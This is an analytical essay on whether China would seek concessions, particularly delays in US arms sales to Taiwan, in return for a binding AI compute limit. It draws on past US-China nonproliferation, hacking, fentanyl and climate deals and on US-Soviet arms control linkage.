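A big arms sale to Taiwan evidently does not always end cooperation between China and the United States. Trump's administration authorised a record $11 billion of arms for Taiwan in December 2025. China sanctioned American defence companies and held military drills around the island, but it kept the trade truce and still received Trump the following May.

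A second package, worth $14 billion, includes missiles, air-defence systems and equipment for shooting down drones. Lawmakers approved it in January, but it cannot advance until Trump formally sends it to Congress, according to *Trump Weighs Taiwan Arms Package After Summit* (2026), an Associated Press report published by LatestLY.

Trump discussed the Taiwan arms package with Xi in May. Analysts told the Associated Press that this may have violated Reagan's legally nonbinding assurance about consulting Beijing on such sales. On the flight home, Trump said, "I made no commitment," according to Colorado Politics' *Trump leaves China without making a 'determination' on Taiwan arms sale* (2026). He also called the package "a very good negotiating chip".

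By late November Trump still had not approved the arms sale to Taiwan, and each upcoming summit with Xi gave him another reason to wait. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute expected no announcement for at least another month, and thought it might come after the December summit in Florida, according to Fakti's *No breakthrough on Taiwan issue after Trump–Xi meeting*. In September, analysts in Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026) had made much the same point about the two meetings then still ahead.

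The delay pushes Taiwan further back in the queue for scarce weapons while China's forces keep growing, as Buckley and Chang Chien explain in *Diplomatic gambit*. Xin Qiang of Fudan University told them that a continued delay might be Beijing's most important demand. The Chinese readout of the September summit does not say whether Xi made that demand, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Xi urges Trump to oppose Taiwan independence, cooperate on AI at summit*.

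Talks on a binding AI limit could take years. If Washington withheld arms from Taiwan throughout to keep Beijing negotiating, Taiwan would lose far more than it has in 2026, even though China had not yet signed anything.

### Would Beijing raise Taiwan in a bargain over AI?

The main reason to expect Beijing to ask for concessions on Taiwan is that it cares about Taiwan more than anything else it wants from Washington, and a binding limit on AI would be the biggest thing Washington has asked of it in decades. The nearest comparison is the opening of diplomatic relations, when all of Beijing's conditions concerned Taiwan. Trump has also said publicly that he regards arms for Taiwan as a bargaining chip, and it would be strange if Chinese negotiators did not test that. They might see a change in US wording, from "does not support" Taiwan's independence to "oppose", as an easy thing to ask for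 because it would cost Trump no money and need no vote in Congress.

However, Beijing has good reasons to keep Taiwan out of the deal. It holds that the island already belongs to China and that American arms sales interfere in its internal affairs. Accepting a limit on its own AI in exchange for an end to the sales would imply that Washington was entitled to bargain over them. It would also encourage later presidents to resume the sales and demand new concessions for stopping. Beijing would much rather have Washington accept restraint on Taiwan as an obligation it already has.

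Beijing has also won concessions on Taiwan without giving up anything in return. In ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, a September 2025 discussion among China specialists, one contributor noted that while Trump was seeking a summit, Washington effectively refused to let Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, pass through New York, halted a visit by his defence minister, and did not approve a $400 million arms package. The contributor thought Beijing had obtained these concessions by holding out the prospect of the summit. Trump later said that Taiwan did not come up when he and Xi agreed the truce in Busan, according to The Straits Times' *Xi tells Trump that Taiwan's 'return' is key to post-war order*. If both accounts are right, Taiwan was not part of the deal itself but influenced how Washington behaved beforehand.

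American law limits what a president can promise on Taiwan. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 requires Washington to provide the island with defensive arms, so a written promise to stop selling them would conflict with it. A formal treaty would also need the support of two-thirds of the Senate, where members of both parties pressed Trump to approve the arms sale before he left for Beijing. An open concession over Taiwan would probably prevent ratification, so Beijing would avoid demanding one if it wanted a limit on AI, but might find the demand useful if it wanted the treaty to fail.

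These rules do much less to stop a president from holding arms back. Congress can vote to block a sale he proposes, but it has no easy way to make him propose one. The concession Beijing could most realistically get is therefore a quiet, unwritten delay in arms sales. This is also the hardest concession to see and the easiest to reverse, because the next president can send the delayed package to Congress on his first day.

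James Chen of Tamkang University in Taiwan told The Straits Times that Trump does not want Taipei to become an obstacle to a broader agreement with Beijing, but has not shown any intention of giving up Taiwan for a major strategic gain.

I expect Beijing would make AI talks conditional on U.S. restraint over Taiwan for as long as they last. Alongside the talks, it would probably also press Washington to say that it "opposes" Taiwan independence, but would be willing to sign an AI agreement without that statement.

 

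### Taiwan's chip factories

Taiwan would matter to a compute limit even if its sovereignty were not in dispute. TSMC manufactures nearly all of the advanced processors that Nvidia and other American companies design. With TSMC's production records, inspectors could count chips as they leave the factories instead of searching for them later in thousands of data centres.

Beijing would object if Taiwan signed the agreement as a state, and Taipei would object to Chinese inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities although Taiwan is not a member, under an arrangement that also involves the United States, and Beijing has tolerated this for decades. An AI agreement could avoid both objections in the same way, by having an international body collect TSMC's records without ruling on Taiwan's status.

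The factories also affect what Washington can offer, since most of the Nvidia chips it might offer China would come from Taiwan. Aidan Powers-Riggs of the Center for Strategic and International Studies wrote in the DigiChina forum that buying H200s would tie China's AI industry more closely to supply chains running through the island, which may make such a deal harder for Beijing to accept. He also argued that Trump cannot downgrade American support for Taiwan without endangering America's AI ambitions.

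Taipei has some power because its "N-2" rule restricts TSMC from taking its most advanced manufacturing processes abroad, which keeps the most valuable production in Taiwan. But Feifei Hung of the Asia Society Policy Institute pointed out in the same forum that Taiwan has no seat in the negotiations between Washington and Beijing. The two governments could agree on how to count and ration chips without consulting the people who make them, and would then depend on those people to carry out the agreement.

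## What did Beijing get in earlier agreements with Washington?

Since 1990 China has accepted American requests to restrain its missile sales, its nuclear exports, its commercial hacking and its trade in the chemicals used to make fentanyl. Each time it either received something or avoided a punishment. It has also made other agreements with Washington without getting anything visible in return.

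### Missile exports

In the early 1990s the United States wanted China to stop selling ballistic missiles to Pakistan. It judged Chinese sales by the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), voluntary guidelines from 1987 against exporting missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres or more. China's M-11 missile met that threshold. China did not belong to the MTCR, but American law required sanctions on foreign organisations that sold such missiles or the technology to make them.

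Kan (2012), in *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, a history from the Congressional Research Service, describes two rounds of sanctions and waivers. The first sanctions, in June 1991, affected exports of supercomputers, satellites and missile technology to China. Beijing tentatively promised to follow the guidelines, and Washington waived the sanctions in March 1992. That November China delivered 34 complete M-11s to Pakistan, as a former CIA official later told the Senate. (Kan thinks China had probably planned the delivery before the F-16 sale to Taiwan, which weakens the theory that it was retaliation.)

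Washington imposed new sanctions on China in August 1993, over missile equipment. In October 1994 the American and Chinese foreign ministers signed a statement in which China agreed not to export missiles of this class and the United States agreed to waive the sanctions. Washington waived them the next month. American intelligence later reported that China was instead helping Pakistan build a missile factory.

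The most explicit trade came on 21 November 2000. China's foreign ministry said China had no intention of helping any country develop missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and would publish a full list of controlled missile exports. The same day, the State Department waived sanctions over past Chinese help to Pakistan and Iran. It also agreed to resume processing licences for launching American satellites on Chinese rockets, and to discuss extending an agreement on commercial launches.

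Both texts appear in Disarmament Diplomacy's *China Missile Export & US Sanctions Announcements* (2000). The American spokesman, Richard Boucher, said the United States was acting "in exchange" for the Chinese commitment. The Chinese statement mentions neither sanctions nor satellites, and presents the commitment as China's own policy. Beijing could therefore accept the American concessions without admitting that it had made the commitment in return. An AI deal might take a similar form, with China announcing training limits and the United States announcing a decision on chip licences within a few hours of each other.

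Neither side got much of what it had bargained for. Kan cites a press report that a Chinese company sent Pakistan 12 shipments of missile components in early 2001. Washington sanctioned a Chinese company that September, which blocked satellite exports again. The Arms Control Association reported that in October American officials said they were disappointed that China could not give "authoritative assurances" that it was fully carrying out the deal. The launch agreement expired at the end of the year, and the Congressional Research Service (2003) noted that China had made no commercial satellite launches since 2000. Beijing published the promised export list in August 2002, 21 months after the pledge and two months before Jiang Zemin visited George W. Bush in Texas.

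China's conduct did improve over time. According to a later Congressional Research Service brief, the Chinese government has apparently ended its direct involvement in nuclear and missile transfers, but Chinese companies and individuals still export relevant goods, particularly to Iran. How much the government knew about its companies' sales was always in dispute. CIA director George Tenet told the Senate in 2002 that Chinese firms sometimes acted alone and sometimes with the government's approval. The same dispute would arise if inspectors caught a Chinese company training a model above an agreed limit and Beijing denied knowing about it.

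A more generous American offer had already failed. Kan describes a purported White House memo from March 1998 that proposed more satellite launches, a blanket waiver of sanctions and American support for Chinese membership of the Missile Technology Control Regime in return for Chinese controls on missile exports. At the Beijing summit that June, China said only that it was "actively studying" whether to join.

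According to a magazine report from the time that Kan cites, China also asked Washington at that summit to promise not to sell missile defences to Taiwan, in return for a Chinese promise to stop missile sales to Iran. The two sides reached no agreement. If the report is right, Beijing has at least once tried to exchange restraint elsewhere for a concession on Taiwan, which makes a similar request in AI talks somewhat more plausible.

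### Nuclear exports and American reactors

China and the United States signed an agreement in 1985 to let American companies sell nuclear reactors to China. Congress then required the president to certify that China's policy and practice on nuclear exports met American standards, and it demanded further assurances after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989. *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (Kan and Holt, 2007) explains that no president issued the certification until 1998, partly because of Chinese dealings with Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme.

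Washington first tried pressure. In early 1996 the press reported that a Chinese state company had sold Pakistan 5,000 ring magnets for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The sale was worth about $70,000, but it put far larger business at risk when the State Department had the US Export-Import Bank suspend financing for American deals in China for a month. On 11 May China promised not to help nuclear facilities that lacked international safeguards. Washington dropped the idea of sanctions and the bank resumed normal lending. Officials said they had no evidence that the Chinese government had knowingly helped Pakistan's weapons programme, which also let them avoid sanctions that would have hurt Boeing and Westinghouse.

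The larger bargain came in October 1997, when Jiang made a state visit to Washington. Beijing had asked for the 1985 agreement to take effect. In the weeks before the visit, it issued rules on nuclear exports and joined the Zangger Committee, a group of nuclear exporters. Its foreign minister also gave Secretary of State Madeleine Albright a confidential letter promising that China would start no new nuclear projects in Iran after finishing two small ones. President Bill Clinton said that "on the basis of these steps and assurances" he would go ahead with the agreement. He certified China's conduct in January 1998, and the agreement took effect in March.

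China was already losing some of the business it agreed to give up. It had suspended a reactor sale to Iran in 1995, and in 1996 it had told American officials that it would not supply a uranium conversion plant, ostensibly because Iran could not pay. Russia was replacing it as Iran's supplier, and Israel had been pressing China to stop. Washington gave up little too, since American companies would profit from what it offered. They were lobbying for access to a market worth up to $50 billion, much as Nvidia has lobbied for chip sales.

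Congress was more hostile. The House voted 393 to 29 to lengthen its review of the agreement from 30 to 120 days, although Congress did not block it. Beijing then waited years for the benefits. By April 2000 American officials had held up 16 applications to export nuclear technology, because the two governments could not agree on assurances that China would not pass it on to other countries. Westinghouse signed a contract for four reactors in July 2007, almost ten years after the summit. A Chinese negotiator who remembers this might insist on receiving chips before accepting a limit, or at least at the same time.

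China kept the promise on Iran better than its missile pledges, though not perfectly. In early 1998 American officials discovered that a Chinese state company was negotiating to sell Iran hundreds of tons of a chemical used in processing uranium. Washington protested and Beijing stopped the sale. According to Kan, US intelligence reported that China appeared to be keeping the pledge, but dropped that judgment in early 2001. In 2003 Tenet warned that Chinese firms might be backing away from the pledge.

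### Commercial hacking

In September 2015 Xi and Barack Obama announced that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking, or knowingly support such theft, to help its companies. *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm* (Burke, 2021) states that no Chinese leader had previously accepted the American distinction between hacking for commercial gain and hacking for national security.

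Washington got this promise by threatening China with sanctions. The Justice Department had indicted Chinese military officers for economic espionage in 2014, and in April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on foreign hackers. By August his officials were preparing to use it against Chinese companies. After the press reported the plan, Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's top security official, to Washington to negotiate, according to PBS. The Americans then held off on the sanctions, apparently to avoid "casting a shadow" over Xi's coming state visit, Fortune (2015) reported.

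Through the 2015 agreement on espionage, China escaped a penalty and Xi got a successful visit. Christopher Painter, formerly the State Department's senior cyber official, said in *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage* (Mitchell, 2018) that the United States "didn't give up anything" and had kept all its options, including sanctions. He also said it took two years of pressure to bring China to the table. The ban on stealing secrets for companies applied to both countries but demanded little of the United States, which said it didn't do this anyway.

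The security company FireEye's count of intrusions by suspected Chinese groups fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). But the decline began more than a year before the pledge. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) lists other likely causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and the public exposure of Chinese hackers. The hackers may also have become harder to detect.

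By 2018 American officials and experts disagreed about whether China was still complying. The US Trade Representative, who was building a case for tariffs, said China had violated the agreement. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Mitchell that most people thought the agreement was holding. Painter was not convinced that the Trade Representative had shown a breach by the Chinese state.

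Burke offers several explanations for the later breakdown. Xi may never have meant to keep the promise for long, or he may have seen it as a personal commitment to Obama that ended when Trump took office. Or China may not have thought it was breaking the rule. Neither president had defined the line between commercial and security hacking, and many technologies have both civilian and military uses, so Chinese leaders could regard stealing them as a matter of national security. Almost every advanced AI model also has both uses, so a limit with a loosely worded exemption for national security would let each side honestly believe that the other was cheating.

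### Fentanyl

Beijing has received concessions at least twice for cooperating on drugs. In 2020 the US Commerce Department added a forensic science institute run by China's police ministry to the Entity List over abuses of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Chinese officials complained that the listing made them less willing to help with fentanyl, the synthetic opioid behind most American overdose deaths. Chinese companies are the main source of the chemicals that Mexican gangs use to make fentanyl.

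In November 2023, a day after Xi met Biden at Woodside, the Commerce Department took China's Institute of Forensic Science off the Entity List, which restricts exports to the organizations on it. The State Department acknowledged that it had weighed the removal against the steps China was willing to take on drug chemicals. China resumed the counternarcotics cooperation it had suspended in 2022, warned its chemical companies about illegal sales, and joined a working group that first met in January 2024. That September it placed three more fentanyl ingredients under control. American overdose deaths fell sharply in 2024, but so many things changed at once that it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to China.

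Trump was not satisfied, and in February 2025 he imposed a 10 per cent tariff on Chinese goods over fentanyl, which he doubled in March. At Busan in October he cut it back to 10 per cent in return for a Chinese promise to stop some chemical shipments to North America. In November Beijing began requiring licences for exports of 13 drug-making chemicals to the United States, Canada and Mexico. In both deals the link between the concession and the promise was public.

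The tariff cut was worth far more than the institute's removal. The tariff covered nearly everything China sells to the United States, while the removal gave a police laboratory access to American equipment and spared the ministry some embarrassment. But both concessions reversed penalties that Washington had imposed, and the tariff cut left in place half of a tax introduced earlier that year.

### Agreements without a visible payment

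In November 2014 Xi and Obama announced climate targets together in Beijing. China would try to stop its carbon dioxide emissions from rising by around 2030 and get about a fifth of its energy from non-fossil sources by then. The United States would cut its emissions to at least 26 per cent below their 2005 level by 2025. Each government set its own target, neither was binding, and Washington offered China nothing visible in return. (The two governments also settled a dispute over tariffs on technology products at that summit, but nobody has shown that one depended on the other.)

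China could agree to the emissions target fairly easily. It already wanted cleaner air and a large renewable energy industry, and the target let its emissions grow for another decade and a half. Xi later tightened the date to before 2030. The United States was less consistent. Trump announced in 2017 that he would withdraw it from the Paris climate agreement, and announced a second withdrawal in 2025.

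Washington also gave Beijing nothing visible in return for the November 2024 statement that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement has no verification, so outsiders cannot tell whether either side is keeping to it. McGuire suspects that it is a unique case, because he can think of no other military capability for which both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI. If he is right, even a modest extension, for example to conventional missiles, would require both countries to give up more than they did here.

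### Wang Yi's oasis

Beijing has said it dislikes isolated deals. In 2021 the Biden administration wanted to cooperate with China on climate while confronting it on trade, technology and human rights. Jonathan Pershing, an adviser to the American climate envoy John Kerry, told Congress that the issues were "things we distinguish, and we can separate out", according to CNN (2021).

Kerry went to Tianjin that September and spoke by video to Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister. Wang told him that the United States wanted climate cooperation to be an oasis in the relationship, but that an oasis surrounded by deserts would sooner or later become desert too. In the Chinese account, China Daily's *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2021), he also says Washington should stop "containing and suppressing" China and respond to the "two lists" and "three bottom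 lines". The lists, which Chinese diplomats had given the Americans in July, contained specific complaints about matters such as sanctions on Chinese officials and the extradition case against Meng Wanzhou, a Huawei executive. The bottom lines were that Washington must not challenge China's political system, obstruct its development or infringe its sovereignty.

U.S. climate envoy Kerry said climate was "not a geostrategic weapon", according to *U.S. climate envoy Kerry urges China to keep politics out*. In *Climate crisis*, a South China Morning Post column, Shi argued that China saw climate diplomacy as part of a grand bargain. Biden would not trade concessions for climate progress, which left Kerry with very little to offer.

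Wang's remark is the clearest official refusal to negotiate one issue separately from the rest of the relationship, and an AI negotiator should expect to hear something similar. But Beijing did not act on it consistently. In November 2021, ten weeks after the call, the two governments issued a joint climate declaration in Glasgow, and China promised a national plan on methane. Washington had met almost none of Beijing's demands. It had let Meng go home in September after she reached a deal with prosecutors, which the White House said was a matter for the Justice Department alone. Her case was on one of the lists, so her release may have helped, but the sanctions and export controls stayed in place.

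Nine months later, China suspended climate talks over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The declaration and the suspension suggest a more exact reading of Wang's warning, that Beijing will sometimes make a separate agreement while relations are poor but does not promise to protect it when they get worse.

### What Washington paid for

The table compares the main cases. The costs to China are rough judgments.

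| Restraint | Cost to China | What Beijing received | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile exports, 1992 and 1994 | High: arms sales to a close partner | Waivers of US sanctions | Poorly |
| Missile exports, 2000 | High | Another waiver; satellite licensing, soon lost | Poorly at first, better later |
| Nuclear projects in Iran, 1997 | Moderate: a business already in decline | Access to US reactors | Partly |
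| Commercial hacking, 2015 | Moderate to high | No sanctions; a smooth state visit | Disputed |
| Fentanyl, 2023 and 2025 | Low | A laboratory off the Entity List; a halved tariff | Formally yes; effect unclear |
| Climate targets, 2014 | Low | Nothing visible | The emissions peak is not yet due |
| Human control of nuclear weapons, 2024 | Very low | Nothing visible | Nobody can check |

Washington used concessions or coercion to get every restraint that required a major sacrifice from China, and gave nothing visible in return for two of those that required little. A binding AI limit would require a greater sacrifice than anything in the table, so this record suggests that Beijing would expect concessions in return or would have to fear something worse.

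Most of Washington's concessions came from the same field as the promise China made in return. China got satellite launches for restraint on missiles, reactors for restraint on nuclear exports, and relief from a fentanyl tariff for controls on fentanyl chemicals. This pattern suggests that Beijing would first seek concessions on chips in a deal on AI. Nearly all of the concessions also removed an American penalty or restriction, as the Busan truce did.

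China was no more reliable when it received concessions. It broke the 1992 and 2000 missile pledges within months, although it had received waivers for both, while the hacking pledge, for which it received only the absence of sanctions, may have held for several years. One possible reason is that the waivers removed penalties for past conduct and left China with little to lose afterwards, whereas the threat of sanctions remained after the September 2015 hacking pledge. Satellite licences were the only part of the 2000 bargain that Washington could still withdraw, and it did so within ten months, but the missile components were reportedly already in Pakistan.

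### Cases that do not fit

Fentanyl is the odd case in the table because Washington twice made concessions to get China to license a few chemicals, which China could do with little sacrifice. The obvious explanation is that American presidents badly wanted Chinese help with a drug that was killing tens of thousands of Americans a year, and Beijing knew it. What Beijing can get for a restraint therefore depends on how much Washington wants it as well as on how much China gives up.

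Nuclear testing is an exception that is harder to explain. China stopped testing on 30 July 1996 and signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty that September, without visibly getting anything from the United States in return. This was a real sacrifice because China had carried out 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000, so a ban preserved the American lead in knowledge about warheads. Chinese arms control doctrine is supposed to rule out that kind of bargain.

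The test ban was easier for China to accept because it applied equally to every signatory and because China would have been blamed for blocking a treaty that most developing countries wanted. It also helped that China finished a series of tests first, setting off the last bomb the day before its moratorium began. Like the United States, China has never ratified the treaty. American officials have since said they suspect China of conducting very small tests, which China denies. Even so, the ban is probably the best precedent for the view that China might accept a cap on AI training without getting something in return. It also suggests that Chinese developers would try to complete their largest planned training runs before the cap took effect.

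The Chemical Weapons Convention supports the same conclusion. China accepted intrusive inspections of its chemical industry, and the visible benefit was membership of a treaty that also bound the United States. In the bilateral cases, by contrast, Washington mostly asked China to give up things the United States was keeping. Equal obligations may therefore reduce what Beijing demands in return, though an equal cap on AI training would still leave the gap in chips between the two countries.

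Offering benefits does not always produce an agreement either. The 1998 offer failed, perhaps because China thought the benefits were too small or expected to get more of them later without joining the MTCR.

The sample is too small to support a precise prediction. It contains fewer than a dozen agreements, and they are not independent, since four involved missile or nuclear exports and Clinton negotiated three of those. We also hear less about deals that failed in private, some of which may have failed because China asked for too much. Calling a restraint a large sacrifice because China got something in return would make the pattern true by definition. I have tried to judge the size of each sacrifice from what China was selling or doing at the time, but someone else might reasonably consider the hacking pledge a small one, since Xi was already bringing his hackers under control.

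Still, China does not always demand concessions, since it signed the test ban without them. Nor does it always insist on settling the wider relationship first, since it signed the Glasgow declaration with most of its complaints unanswered. But most of the bargains date from a time when China was far weaker. In 1997 it wanted American reactors and a state visit for its president, and it could not shut down American factories by withholding minerals. Kan observed in 2012 that Beijing still approached nonproliferation more as part of its relationship with the United States than as a commitment to international standards. If it approaches AI the same way, its demands will depend on the state of that relationship when the talks begin, and it now has much more to bargain with.

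## How did Washington and Moscow tie arms control to other issues?

China has never agreed with the United States on numerical limits for its strategic weapons, but the Soviet Union did so several times. Washington and Moscow repeatedly tried to make arms control depend on other issues, such as the Vietnam War, emigration or missile defence. A few of these links helped produce an agreement, but more delayed or wrecked one. Wu Riqiang, a security scholar at Renmin University in Beijing, argues in *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition* that China may soon have to accept some form of arms control and should study this history first.

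### The agreements of 1963

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in the late 1950s, and all three stopped testing while they talked. Wu writes that they came very close to an agreement. In May 1960, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. A summit in Paris collapsed over the incident, and the test-ban talks failed too. Moscow resumed testing in 1961 and Washington soon followed.

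The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. McGuire points out that they reached their first two agreements about nine months later. One set up a hotline, a pair of telegraph lines that connected the two capitals day and night. The other banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Underground tests stayed legal, so the two sides no longer needed the on-site inspections they had been arguing about for years.

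Neither side had to make a concession on another issue to get the test ban. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, asked for the two opposing alliances, NATO and the Warsaw Pact, to sign a non-aggression pact at the same time. The Western negotiators promised only to discuss it with their allies, and Moscow signed the test ban anyway. The missile crisis, however, had ended in a package deal. Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba, and John F. Kennedy promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

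McGuire thinks the crisis gave American and Soviet leaders a visceral sense of responsibility, and that China's leaders have had no similar experience. An AI disaster might teach them the same responsibility, but he considers it reckless to wait for one. The test ban is also a weaker precedent than it seems. Wu judges that it did not substantively restrict either superpower's nuclear weapons, since both could keep testing underground. Shared fear produced a quick agreement without side payments, but the agreement required little of either side, much like the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons.

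### Kissinger's linkage

In 1968 Washington and Moscow agreed to start talks on strategic weapons, the long-range missiles and bombers they could use to strike each other. The Soviet Union then invaded Czechoslovakia, and President Lyndon Johnson shelved the talks. When Richard Nixon took office in January 1969, he and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, wanted something in return for reviving them.

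Around the turn of the year, Kissinger had told a Soviet contact that the new administration wanted more progress in Vietnam and the Middle East before it committed to arms talks. He hoped Moscow would press North Vietnam to settle the war and help broker peace between Israel and the Arab states. Nixon also wanted secure access to West Berlin, which lay deep inside East Germany.

Nixon raised Berlin with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, on 17 February. Malcolm Toon, the American diplomat who drafted the record of their meeting, thought the Soviets were intrigued by the prospect of negotiations but "uneasy as to the real meaning of linkage", according to an *Editorial Note* by the State Department's Office of the Historian. Toon suspected they feared a return to the 1950s, when President Dwight Eisenhower had made progress on arms control depend on a settlement over Germany.

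Nixon's policy of linkage delayed the arms talks by less than a year. They opened in November 1969, before there was peace in Vietnam or the Middle East. In September 1971, Moscow agreed to guarantee Western access to Berlin, but West Germany had refused to ratify its own treaty with Moscow without such a guarantee, so Nixon deserves only part of the credit. He got very little from Moscow in the Middle East, and in October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel with Soviet weapons.

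Vietnam was the hardest test of the policy. In spring 1972, weeks before Nixon was due in Moscow to sign an arms agreement, North Vietnam launched a large offensive with Soviet weapons. According to the Nixon Foundation, Nixon let Kissinger extend a preparatory visit to Moscow only if Kissinger thought he could make progress on Vietnam. In May Nixon had the navy mine North Vietnam's harbours, which Soviet ships were using. Both governments now had grounds to cancel the summit, but they held it two weeks later as planned. Each evidently wanted an agreement more than it wanted to punish the other over Vietnam.

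#### What went into SALT I

The agreement Washington and Moscow signed, SALT I (named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks), had two parts, according to the University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*. One froze certain offensive weapons for five years. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, restricted missile defences indefinitely.

In the deal, the United States accepted limits on its missile defences in exchange for limits on Soviet missiles. Moscow feared that American defences would cancel out its ability to retaliate, and Washington worried about Soviet missiles, which already outnumbered its own and were increasing by about 200 a year. Wu notes that Washington gave up little, because Congress did not plan to fund a large missile defence anyway.

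Wu also describes a demand that Kissinger meant Moscow to refuse. Supporters of disarmament in the United States wanted deep cuts, or a ban on missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads. Kissinger preferred a narrower deal, but he advised Nixon to propose a more ambitious one first and added a requirement for on-site inspections, which he knew Moscow would never accept. Moscow refused, and Kissinger got the deal he wanted. If Beijing made a demand about Taiwan, American negotiators would likewise have to work out whether it wanted the demand met or refused.

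Economic benefits followed soon after the summit. In July 1972 Washington offered Moscow $750 million in credit to buy American grain. In October the two governments signed a trade agreement that promised Soviet goods the same low tariffs as goods from most other countries. Nixon and Kissinger hoped that trade would give Moscow a reason to behave well. But it is hard to say how much the prospect of trade contributed to SALT I, since Moscow also had good military reasons to sign.

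Nixon also had to make concessions at home. SALT I let the Soviet Union keep up to 2,347 land-based and submarine-launched missiles and the United States only 1,710, which infuriated Henry Jackson, an influential Democratic senator. Jackson eventually supported the agreement, but he added an amendment requiring equal limits in future. Wu writes that Nixon also promised Jackson a purge of the government's arms control agency, where only four of the 17 senior officials were left by early 1974.

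### Emigration and Afghanistan

In 1972 the Soviet government imposed an exit tax on educated Jews who wanted to emigrate, set so high that few could pay it, according to the encyclopedia entry *Jackson-Vanik Agreement*. Jackson then proposed giving Moscow lower tariffs and American credits only if it let people leave. Congress passed the measure, known as the Jackson–Vanik amendment, in December 1974.

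Kissinger had tried to satisfy Jackson with private Soviet assurances on emigration. Jackson made them public, and Moscow responded by publishing a letter from its foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, rejecting Jackson's version of them. On 14 January 1975 Kissinger announced that the Soviet Union would not bring the 1972 trade agreement into force. Michigan State University Libraries' catalogue entry for a recording of his press conference, *Henry Kissinger tells a press conference that the Soviets have pulled out* (1975), gives the reason as interference in Soviet internal affairs.

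Jackson instead blamed limits on US lending. Congress had also capped US Export-Import Bank loans to the Soviet Union at $300 million over four years, as the Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported in *Drive Under Way to Change U.S. Law on Soviet Trade*. In JTA's *Jackson Disappointment over Limits of U.S. Funds for Siberian Development*, he says Moscow had wanted billions for Siberian oil and gas and lost interest when it could not get them. He had an obvious motive for blaming something other than his own amendment, but both explanations may be right, because Congress had made the agreement both more humiliating for Moscow and less valuable.

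The Jackson–Vanik amendment did not achieve its purpose at first. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975, although the decline had begun before the amendment passed. Moscow had been willing to let people leave under a quiet understanding, but not under an American law. Beijing might react similarly if Congress attached conditions on Xinjiang or Hong Kong to the chip licences in an AI deal. Such conditions are also hard to remove. Congress kept the amendment in force against Russia until 2012, two decades after the Soviet Union dissolved.

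Arms control continued despite the dispute. In November 1974 President Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, met in Vladivostok and agreed on the outline of a second treaty, SALT II. Each country could have up to 2,400 missiles and bombers, and up to 1,320 of the missiles could carry multiple warheads.

Jimmy Carter could have turned the Vladivostok outline into a treaty soon after he became president in 1977. He asked for deeper cuts instead, and the negotiations lasted until June 1979. That December, before the Senate had voted on SALT II, the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Carter saw no hope of approval and set the treaty aside.

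SALT II faced opposition even before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan because many Americans thought Carter was too weak towards Moscow. Still, if the treaty had been signed in 1977, the Senate might have approved it two years before the invasion. Until it was ratified, an AI treaty would face the same danger, above all from a crisis over Taiwan. But Washington and Moscow largely observed SALT II's limits for several years without ratifying it, so a crisis that prevents ratification would not necessarily stop both sides from observing an AI treaty's limits.

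### Reykjavik and the INF Treaty

In 1983 Ronald Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a defence against ballistic missiles, partly based in space. Moscow feared, as it had before SALT I, that the United States would use its better technology to cancel out Soviet missiles. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, tried to stop SDI by making missile cuts conditional on restricting it.

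Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. Gorbachev offered to halve strategic weapons and to remove all intermediate-range missiles, such as the Soviet SS-20, from Europe. According to Wu, the two men almost agreed to eliminate nuclear weapons altogether. But Gorbachev insisted that the United States confine SDI tests to the laboratory, and Reagan wanted to carry out any test the ABM Treaty allowed. Neither gave way, and they left without any agreement.

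In the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, Reagan complained afterwards that Moscow had tied every area of nuclear arms control into one package aimed at "killing" SDI. He called this a major step backward because the two leaders had agreed at their previous summit to speed up work on a separate interim agreement on intermediate-range missiles.

#### How Gorbachev dropped the link

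Soviet documents in the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) show how Moscow changed its mind about negotiating the issues as a package. In early February 1987, a group of prominent Americans, including Kissinger, told the Soviet military chief, Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, that further progress was impossible while the issues remained tied together. Akhromeev insisted on keeping the package. But on 25 February, Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev wrote a memo urging Gorbachev to "untie" it.

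Yakovlev's argument was mainly about American politics. Reagan had less than two years left in office, and the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, had weakened him. If Moscow wanted any agreement before he left, it would have to offer something new. The Soviet Union was also about to resume nuclear testing, and a bold proposal would limit the damage to its image in Europe.

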